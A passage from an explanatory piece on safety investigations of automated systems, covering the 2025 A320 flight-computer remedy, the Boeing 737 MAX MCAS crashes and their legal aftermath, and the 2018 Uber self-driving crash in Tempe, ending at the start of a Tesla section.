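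The official position has changed little. In January 2026 the NTSB reported Airbus's concern that the software might have contributed, but gave no cause. Besides examining the ELACs, its investigators had sent other components to their manufacturers. In May, Daniels wrote that the investigation was still open and that Airbus had released nothing further. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued on 8 July to replace the emergency directive, still describes an ELAC malfunction as a "possible contributing factor". It also lets airlines install later approved versions of the computer instead of L103+. The NTSB appears to have published no further findings by early December 2026.

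### When to act before the cause is proved

An accident usually has a chain of causes, and engineers can prevent a repeat without understanding all of them. On the Qantas flight, something made a processor mislabel its data, and the flight control software then turned the false data into a dive. The ATSB never explained the mislabelling, but Airbus could fix the software without that explanation, because flight computers ought to withstand one faulty data unit whatever caused the fault. Once the engineers had found the flaw in the 1.2-second rule, they could remove it and show from the logic of the new software that the same sequence would no longer cause a dive.

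The case for the JetBlue remedy rests more on the balance of risks. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right and the remedy works, L the harm to expect from waiting if so, and c the cost of acting now, including any new danger that the remedy brings. Acting is worthwhile if

pL > c.

If the cost is one hundredth of the harm, a probability of just over 1 per cent is enough. That is far short of proof, and less than a court would need to award damages.

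L is large because the fleet is large. Suppose that 6,000 aircraft each fly eight hours a day, or about 17.5 million hours a year in total, and that the fault occurs once in ten million hours. An individual aircraft would almost certainly never experience it, but the fleet would have nearly two events a year. The Qantas investigation lasted 38 months. In that time, airlines could expect five or six more events, any of which might be worse than the one over the Gulf. These rates are invented, and nobody has published the real fault rate, but if it is close to the one assumed here, waiting for certainty would be hard to defend.

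The burden was small for most of the fleet because technicians could restore software that airlines had already flown. In an emergency, that is safer than installing new code. Airbus wrote the 1.2-second hold to solve a real problem, tested it and still introduced a flaw that stayed hidden for about 17 years. An emergency patch would have had far less testing. Airlines that return to an old version lose whatever the new one improved, but the old version's faults are more likely to be known.

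The 2008 pilot procedure had similar advantages. It was cheap and easy to withdraw, and Airbus corrected it within about a week after the December flight exposed a defect. A remedy that is expensive, hard to reverse or risky needs stronger evidence. Grounding every A320 until the NTSB finished its investigation, for example, would have required much stronger evidence than a possible contributing factor.

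Acting early also makes it tempting to stop investigating, because a period without events after the remedy can seem to confirm the diagnosis when it does not. At the hypothetical rate of one event in ten million hours, the fleet would average 1.75 events a year. Even if the remedy did nothing, the chance of a year with no events would be e^(−1.75), or about 17 per cent. The regulators were therefore right to keep the word "possible" in their documents, and Airbus's public reference to solar radiation was firmer than the published evidence allowed.

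Whether the A320 remedy worked depends on the unanswered question about the switchover. If a bit flip exposed a weakness that exists only in L104, going back to L103+ removed the danger. But if the passengers are right about a recurring switchover fault, and that fault predates L104, airlines may have reinstalled software that contains it.

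## The Boeing 737 MAX: a diagnosis that did not prevent the second crash

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA warned airlines that one false angle-of-attack reading could make the aircraft's software push the nose down repeatedly, and that the aircraft might hit the ground. Airlines kept flying the MAX. On 10 March 2019, the same software pushed down the nose of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators had a firmer diagnosis of the MAX, and had it much sooner, than they did of the A320 in 2025, when they ordered a remedy within a month although nobody had proved the diagnosis.

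*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House Transportation Committee report, is the fullest public account of the months between the crashes. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting some 600,000 pages of records and interviewing Boeing and FAA officials. Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so its judgements about motive deserve some caution. But most of the emails and presentations it relies on come from Boeing and the FAA.

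### How MCAS worked

Boeing developed the MAX from a design that the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines tend to push the nose up further when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing wanted pilots to move from the previous 737 to the MAX without simulator training, which would save airlines money, so the two aircraft had to handle alike. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose when the angle of attack gets too high.

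MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The pilot uses the control column to move the elevators, which run along the stabiliser's rear edge. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevators cannot counteract it.

The original software worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If the reading passed a threshold, which depended on speed and altitude, MCAS moved the stabiliser in the nose-down direction at 0.27° per second, up to a limit of 2.5°. A full movement therefore took

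2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds.

The pilots could stop and reverse MCAS's movement of the stabiliser with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. To end the cycle, they had to cut power to the stabiliser's electric motor with a pair of cutout switches.

These rules made sense with a working sensor, because MCAS would lower the nose until the angle of attack fell below the threshold and then stop. If the sensor was stuck on a high reading, lowering the nose did not change the reading, so MCAS kept activating. The stabiliser could then move further out of position with each cycle. If a pilot reversed only 1.5° of each 2.5° movement, it would be 5° out of position after five cycles.

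Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false activation within four seconds, a figure from FAA guidance. By then the stabiliser would have moved only about 1.1°. But in a simulator in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in at least six internal documents, but told the House committee that it could find no record of having informed the FAA.

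In 2016 Boeing raised the limit on each movement from 0.6° to 2.5° but did not redo its failure analysis for the stronger version. That June, a Boeing employee who checked designs on the FAA's behalf asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong. Days later, another engineer considering a test pilot's trouble with repeated activations wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but he did not think this was a safety problem.

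Boeing also asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Most MAX pilots therefore did not know the software existed.

### What the flight recorder showed

The Lion Air aircraft had a faulty replacement sensor, which was the only source of data for MCAS, according to the Indonesian investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019). The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had the same problem, used the cutout switches and landed safely. Their entry in the defect log was incomplete, and nobody repaired the fault before the next crew took off.

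Divers recovered the flight data recorder three days after the crash. Its data, published that November in KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018), showed that the left sensor had read about 20° higher than the right throughout the flight. Once the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down and they trimmed it back up. This happened more than 20 times before they lost control, 13 minutes after take-off.

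Both crews took about eight seconds to respond, twice as long as Boeing had allowed, according to a summary of the final report in the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. In that time the stabiliser could move about 2.2°. Boeing had also reasoned that a pilot could counter MCAS by pulling on the control column alone. When Boeing and the investigators tried this in a simulator in December 2018, the column was too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter with the trim switches.

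### What the FAA and Boeing told pilots

On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin explaining that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause the stabiliser to move for up to ten seconds at a time, and that the movement could then restart. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive. If the stabiliser moved without a command and any of nine other signs appeared, pilots were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches.

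One of the nine signs was an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A software error disabled this alert on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. In its bulletin, Boeing disclosed the problem only in a parenthesis, noting that the alert would appear if the airline had bought an optional display.

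Neither document named MCAS. FAA engineers had mentioned it in a draft of the directive, but the agency removed the reference. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later said that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency, when they needed to recognise a runaway stabiliser and act. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed. She told the committee that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway, and that pilots who did not understand the software would take longer to diagnose it.

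Endsley has the better argument. Dickson was right that a crew does not need to know a system's name to flip a switch. But pilots had time to read the directive on the ground, where an explanation could not have distracted them. Pilots could also easily think they had solved the problem, because the stabiliser stops when they trim and starts again five seconds later.

Boeing named and described MCAS in a message to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for more information. On 27 November its representatives met the American Airlines pilots' union. A Boeing representative called MCAS "a little bit of software" and estimated that a corrected version would take about six weeks. When the pilots objected that a single failure could set it off, a Boeing official answered that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system", which treated the pilot as the backup for the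 sensor. A union official pointed out that the Lion Air pilots had not known that MCAS was on the aircraft.

### The risk estimate of December 2018

On 3 December the FAA estimated the risk of flying the MAX with the directive in force but without new software. It predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a 4,800-aircraft fleet, or about one crash every two years. An FAA review board in Seattle saw the estimate on 11 December, and airlines kept flying the MAX.

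The prediction looks damning, but the FAA did not intend to leave the software alone for 30 years. It expected a corrected version by July 2019, so the relevant figure is the risk over about seven months. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full 30 years, the estimate implies a yearly rate for each aircraft of

15 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 / 9,600.

The fleet reached 387 aircraft by March 2019. Over seven months, a fleet of that size would expect

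387 × (7/12) / 9,600 ≈ 0.02 crashes,

or a chance of about 2 per cent. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because Boeing would have needed years to build 4,800 aircraft. Even so, an official who trusted the estimate could have seen the interim risk as small.

The problem was the FAA's assumption that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly to a false activation. By December 2018, two Lion Air crews had faced one, and one of them had crashed. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes in those seven months would be 50 times as high, or about 1.2. Two flights are far too few to establish a failure rate of one half, and neither crew had read the directive. But the flights did not support a rate of one in a hundred, and neither did the test pilot's ten seconds in the simulator. The FAA needed to show that its conclusion would hold even if pilots did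 much worse than it assumed, and the conclusion would not have held.

It is unclear which senior officials saw the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with its details. The FAA declined to say who else had known of it.

### From the estimate to the grounding

On 17 December Boeing gave the FAA a presentation on how it had developed and certified MCAS. Boeing acknowledged in the slides that it had not analysed false data from a single sensor in its failure assessment, and had not re-evaluated that assessment after making MCAS stronger. It nevertheless concluded that it had broken no rule. In January 2019 the FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS. The agency also found no violation in a draft report dated 8 February, which it never finished.

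Boeing meanwhile proposed that pilots be trained on the revised MCAS through reading material. The FAA agreed on 1 March to evaluate the proposal, but doubted that this training would be enough. In a briefing on 14 February, Bahrami and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to two congressmen as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the MAX. That evening the FAA said that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning, Boeing showed Bahrami the two aircraft's flight paths overlaid. It also reported that a part found at the crash site showed the flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS operates. The FAA grounded the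 fleet at three that afternoon, before anyone had read the Ethiopian aircraft's flight data recorder.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

Boeing's incomplete disclosure explains part of the delay. If the FAA had known in December about the test pilot's ten-second reaction time, it would have had a strong reason to question the one-in-a-hundred assumption. The agency was also still piecing together how MCAS worked, and did not have a full picture until its review in January. But its own directive of 7 November had already stated that one bad sensor could lead to repeated nose-down movements and a crash. That was enough for officials to see that the design was unsafe unless the crew responded quickly and correctly.

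Boeing had no repair ready by March because it needed time to write new software. Airlines could fix most of the A320s in 2025 by reinstalling an earlier version, but the MAX had never carried passengers without MCAS, so there was no earlier version to restore. Boeing's estimate of six weeks was also much too short. In January 2020, updated software stopped the flight control computers of a test aircraft from starting up properly. That April, Boeing reported two more software problems, one of which could have caused a runaway stabiliser in a different way. Installing the first version in a hurry might have been dangerous. But the slow repair was a reason to ground the aircraft until it was ready, and the FAA could have ordered that in November.

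The FAA did not do so mainly because it trusted pilots to prevent another crash. The committee's staff asked Bahrami whether the reliance on one sensor, the unassessed redesign and the broken alert had raised serious red flags for him when the FAA learned of them after the Lion Air crash. He said they had not, because the design of the cockpit "was based on pilot intervention and action". His answer is strong evidence against the theory that fuller disclosure would have changed the decision, because a regulator that considers the pilot an adequate backup will see each newly discovered fault as tolerable.

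The Ethiopian crew had to rely on this backup, and their airline had received the directive. Ethiopian investigators reported in April 2019 that the pilots had used the cutout switches but could not move the stabiliser back by hand with the electric motor off. The recorder showed that electric trim later worked again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The NTSB later argued that the crew could have recovered by managing the emergency properly under the procedures of the time. That may be true, and the aircraft's high speed did make the stabiliser harder to move. But it does not justify the FAA's assumption, because the FAA had to judge in December how often crews would do everything right while several warnings sounded at once.

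Grounding the aircraft would have been expensive, but the previous section's test, pL > c, accounts for that. The harm L was the loss of an airliner with everyone on board. The FAA was already confident of the diagnosis, but it misjudged the chance that the directive would fail. After the second crash, it waited for data showing that both accidents had the same cause. This was the wrong evidence to ask for, because the loss of a second new aircraft within five months was already a good reason to doubt that the interim remedy worked. The foreign regulators had no better data on 12 March, but they put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep flying.

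### The redesign

In its statement on the final Lion Air report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. The table compares them with the original.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two sensors, which must agree |
| Repetition | Could restart five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming | Activates only once in response to a false reading |
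| Authority | Up to 2.5° each time, adding up over several activations | A maximum that the pilot can always override with the control column |

If the two sensors disagree, MCAS stays off, so it does not have to identify the faulty one. The pilot then flies an aircraft that handles slightly differently near a stall. The other changes limit the damage if both sensors are wrong together. One activation cannot build up into a large error, and the pilot can hold the nose up with the column while working out what has happened.

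None of this required new technology, and comparing two sensors would have prevented MCAS from activating on the Lion Air flight. In August 2020 the FAA proposed making the new software compulsory, and that November it lifted the grounding it had imposed 20 months earlier. It also required simulator training, which Boeing had designed the MAX to avoid.

### Who bore the consequences

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge concerned what two Boeing employees had told the FAA about MCAS, not the decision to rely on one sensor, which both Boeing and the FAA's draft review had found to comply with the rules. On the same day, prosecutors filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to its terms. Boeing admitted responsibility for the employees' conduct and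 agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

Prosecutors also charged Mark Forkner, who had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 and had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how much stronger they had made the software, and that he was a scapegoat. A jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of fraud in March 2022. He was the only Boeing employee to stand trial over the MAX. The verdict shows how hard it is to convict one person of deceiving a regulator when knowledge of a design is spread across a company, but it does not mean that the FAA received accurate information.

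The case against Boeing itself lasted almost five years after the charge. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, a timeline of the proceedings, records that prosecutors found Boeing in breach of the agreement in May 2024 for failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement instead and asked him to dismiss the charge. Boeing agreed to spend a further $1.1 billion on fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

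O'Connor granted the request on 6 November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the department had argued that a trial might end in a verdict that spared Boeing further punishment. The judge found that the department had not acted in bad faith, but he criticised the new agreement in his ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025). He had little power to refuse, because courts leave most decisions about whether to prosecute to the government.

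Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the result, and it refused on 31 March 2026 (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*). It held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the 2025 agreement, and that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The families' complaint about the 2021 agreement was stronger, because O'Connor had already ruled that prosecutors violated their rights by negotiating it without them. But the court held that this complaint no longer mattered, since Boeing's breach had ended that agreement.

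Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, objects in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the Fifth Circuit turned the families away in 2023 for coming too early and has now told them they are too late. The court's reasoning about contracts is coherent, but in practice the families never had a chance to undo an agreement that prosecutors had made unlawfully. However, a Boeing lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the 2025 agreement, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026). *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the court declined to rehear the case in May 2026. Boeing therefore has no criminal conviction over the crashes, although prosecutors can bring the charge again if the company breaches the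 new agreement.

Boeing made a plainer admission in civil court. Naoise Connolly Ryan, the first petitioner named in the appeal, lost her husband Mick, a United Nations worker, on the Ethiopian flight. At a trial in Chicago in August 2026, more than seven years after the crash, she heard Boeing accept full responsibility for it in open court for the first time, according to Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*. The jury awarded the family $29 million, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026).

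## The Uber crash in Tempe: reconstructing the last six seconds

Boeing and the FAA relied on pilots to catch a fault in the MAX's software. Uber similarly relied on a paid safety driver in each self-driving car it tested on public roads. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. This was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car.

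The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. Uber meant the system to reach level 4 eventually, but it was still under development, so the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber gave the car's data to the NTSB's investigators, who worked out what the software had done almost to the tenth of a second.

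### The recorded timeline

The table comes from the NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The times when Vasquez looked down and up come from a camera facing her, and the rest comes from the car's log. Lidar measures distance with laser light. The software used the label "other" for an object it could not identify, and a "static" path means it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

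| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What the car or driver did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | – | – | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (lidar) | Static | Car continues |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Static | Car continues |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Car continues |
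| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | Car continues |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Static | Car continues |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Car continues |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Software detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
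| About 1 | – | Bicycle | Unchanged | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Unchanged | Suppression ends; software sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | – | Driver turns the wheel, which switches off the ADS |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Driver brakes |

The car slowed slightly before the crash only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The alert was of no practical use to Vasquez, who had already looked up when it sounded and turned the wheel less than a fifth of a second later.

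### Why the software failed to predict her path

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. An object labeled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay still. When the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions.

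Suppose a person is walking towards the car's lane at 1.4 metres per second and is 4 metres away from it. Two positions recorded half a second apart are enough to work out her speed and direction, and to predict that she will reach the lane in under three seconds. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. It couldn't calculate her speed or direction from the single position it had left, so it relied on what it assumed about objects with the new label. Discarding old positions can make sense if a new label means that the sensors have picked up a different object, but this was the same woman throughout.

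From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle", yet the software kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. The lost history therefore does not explain everything, and the assumption that bicycles follow the traffic seems to have mattered too. At 1.5 seconds, the software predicted that she would stand still and planned a path past her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

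Even if the software had correctly labelled the victim as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people cross away from crosswalks, because it trained its safety drivers with motorised dummies that imitated them.

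### Why the car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk (rate of change in braking) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, or until the driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. The software did not alert the driver when it began.

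Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. That was a reasonable worry, since a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the technical documents behind the final report, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode. The figures do not show how many of these collisions followed needless braking.

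The F-16's collision avoidance system also waits to avoid false alarms, at the risk of acting too late, but once it acts it does everything it can to save the aircraft. Uber's software, by contrast, braked to its limit after its one-second delay only if that would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car therefore braked least when it was too late to avoid a collision, although hitting someone at a lower speed could save their life.

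A rough calculation shows how much the suppression mattered. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping at the maximum permitted braking would have taken

v²/2a = 19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres.

Even without the suppression, the software therefore could not have stopped the car in time within its own limits. The jerk limit meant that the brakes needed more than a second to build up to the permitted force. With that limit but no suppression, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been in the low twenties. These estimates ignore delays in the brakes and the chance that she would have got clear of a slower car.

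Recognizing the danger late therefore did more harm than the suppression. To stop in time under its original limits, the software would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact, when it was still predicting that Herzberg would travel along the next lane.

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, staged the crash with a dummy on a closed course and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy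 or slowed down significantly.

### What the log could not show

The log showed what the software did, but investigators needed Uber and Volvo to explain why the engineers had designed it that way. The NTSB's first account was too simple. In a preliminary report two months after the crash, which KJZZ (2018) covered, the NTSB said the software registered a need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. METRO Magazine reported Uber's explanation that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control. The final report, 18 months later, described the one-second delay and the rule that followed it, which engineers needed to know to correct the design.

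The log also recorded little about the driver. Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet on which safety drivers reported unusual events, and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes. The driver-facing video showed her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip. She looked down at that spot for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes.

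The safety driver's phone was out of the camera's view, so the video did not show its screen. Police obtained records showing that her account had streamed a television show continuously from before the trip until after the crash. According to Fox News, her lawyers said in court that she had been looking at a messaging app used by Uber's employees while the show played. If so, the app was for her job, which might reduce her blame a little, but she was still not watching the road.

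Investigators also had to find out whether an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Tempe police found there had been time to react. It also quoted the opposing view, that there "simply wasn't time for any reaction". The forward-facing video makes the crash look almost unavoidable because Herzberg appears only about two seconds before impact.

Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who was dressed like Herzberg and holding a bicycle. The officer could see the colleague from 637 feet away. This was an easy test, because the car was moving at 5 mph and the officer knew what to look for. The NTSB's more cautious estimate, which allowed for the bend before the crash site, was that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

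### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. The table lists the main problems alongside Uber's corrections.

| Problem at the time of the crash | Uber's correction |
|---|---|
| A new label erased an object's earlier positions | Software keeps all earlier positions |
| Pedestrians had no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk | Software treats such a crossing as a possible goal |
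| Software held back emergency braking for one second | Uber removed the delay |
| Software did not brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash | Software brakes up to its limit even if it cannot avoid a crash |
| Jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed | Limit of 20 |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | It stays on, and Uber's radars use another frequency |
| One safety driver in each car | Two |
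| Supervisors rarely checked the driver-facing video | A camera detects when the driver looks away for several seconds, sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |
| No safety department in the self-driving unit | A separate department under an experienced safety manager |

At the NTSB's request, Uber tested the corrections by running the crash data through its September 2018 software. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than four seconds before impact. The replay is good evidence that the changes would have prevented this crash, but weaker evidence about other crashes, because Uber ran the test itself and its engineers already knew what the software had to get right.

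Uber also reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms. But by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, while the cars in Tempe had driven at up to 45 mph. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some of the changes before the crash, so not all of the improvements resulted from the investigation.

The city of Tempe also made a correction, replacing decorative bricks with rocks on the wide central reservation next to the crash site. The bricks had formed a pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs told people not to cross.

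### Which recommendations took effect

The NTSB made six recommendations, including one that Uber finish setting up a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the organisation. Aurora (2021), which bought Uber's self-driving unit, published an interview in which the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, discussed the board's verdict that Uber had exceeded this recommendation. Only five other highway recommendations had received that rating since 2010. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* dates the closure of the Uber recommendation to April 2024, which is hard to reconcile with an interview from June 2021. It also records that in December 2020 the board closed a recommendation that an association of state vehicle authorities tell the states about the crash and encourage them to review companies' safety plans before allowing tests.

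The four recommendations to governments had much less effect. In two of them, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to make companies submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. NHTSA (2020) refused to make the assessments compulsory, saying that developers did not yet agree on how to evaluate such information. It asked the NTSB to class this response as acceptable, but the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, still classed it as unacceptable.

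In the other two recommendations, the NTSB asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test and to have experts examine the applications. More than six years later, the same page listed the NTSB as still waiting for a response. Reviewers did not need an agreed measure of software safety to ask Uber how it would stop drivers from looking at their phones, though NHTSA was right that a weak assessment could give false reassurance.

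### Who faced the consequences

Streetsblog USA (2019) reported that prosecutors did not charge Uber or its officials, and that the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

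The NTSB does not assign legal blame, but it found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's weak oversight.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for the harm they do. On the usual view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on its experience, so its makers and operators may be unable to predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms that it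 cannot fairly hold anyone responsible for.

The Tempe record gives Matthias's argument little support. People at Uber chose to discard an object's history when its label changed, to delay emergency braking, and to rely on one driver. They could have foreseen the danger in each choice without predicting this crash. The changing labels come closest to what Matthias described, because nobody could have known that the software would switch between three labels for a woman pushing a bicycle. But engineers knew that it would sometimes get labels wrong, and they could have designed the rest of the system to handle those errors. His argument would be stronger for a car in which a learned network also decided when to brake.

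The driver was the only person at Uber to face a criminal charge, which still left a gap in who was punished. Unpredictable software cannot have caused that gap, because investigators traced the main failures to people's decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" better describes what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame when a complex system fails, even if the operator had only limited control over it, and that this protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

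Uber had made its safety drivers' job harder. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. Uber also knew that drivers broke its phone rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them doing so on video, although it seldom reviewed the footage. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked the recordings of Vasquez.

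People also tend to lose attention when they watch a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, and cites research showing that people are worse at spotting failures when they are rare. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in her situation. Jamie Court, president of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, told Detroit News reporter Laing that whenever a person is in the car, that person will get the blame.

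Vasquez had a real duty to watch the road and the means to carry it out. She had little influence over how the software behaved, but she could take control at any moment by braking or steering. An attentive driver would have had at least two seconds to respond. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes training in which drivers learned to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot over the brake. It also notes posters near the drivers' lounge that forbade phone use in the driver's seat. On an earlier lap, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, which is harder to excuse than a mind that wanders after hours of monotony. People who supervise driver assistance in their own cars have a similar duty, though they aren't paid for it.

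This reply shows that Vasquez was not simply a scapegoat, but not that she should have been the only person to face a criminal charge. She was responsible for one car, while Uber was responsible for a fleet and had to plan for drivers who failed. If 100 drivers work each day and one in a hundred looks at a phone for too long, the company should expect a lapse every day. Her conviction may persuade other safety drivers to put their phones away. But a second person in the car, or a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for more than a few seconds, might have saved Herzberg even if the driver ignored the rules.

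## The Tesla crash in Key Largo: who holds the record

After the Tempe crash, Uber gave its car's data to the NTSB. Thirteen months later, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed in Florida and killed a woman. The car sent Tesla a detailed recording of the crash within minutes, but Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it could not find one. They recovered it five and a half years after the crash, from a computer the police had taken from the wreck.

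### The crash

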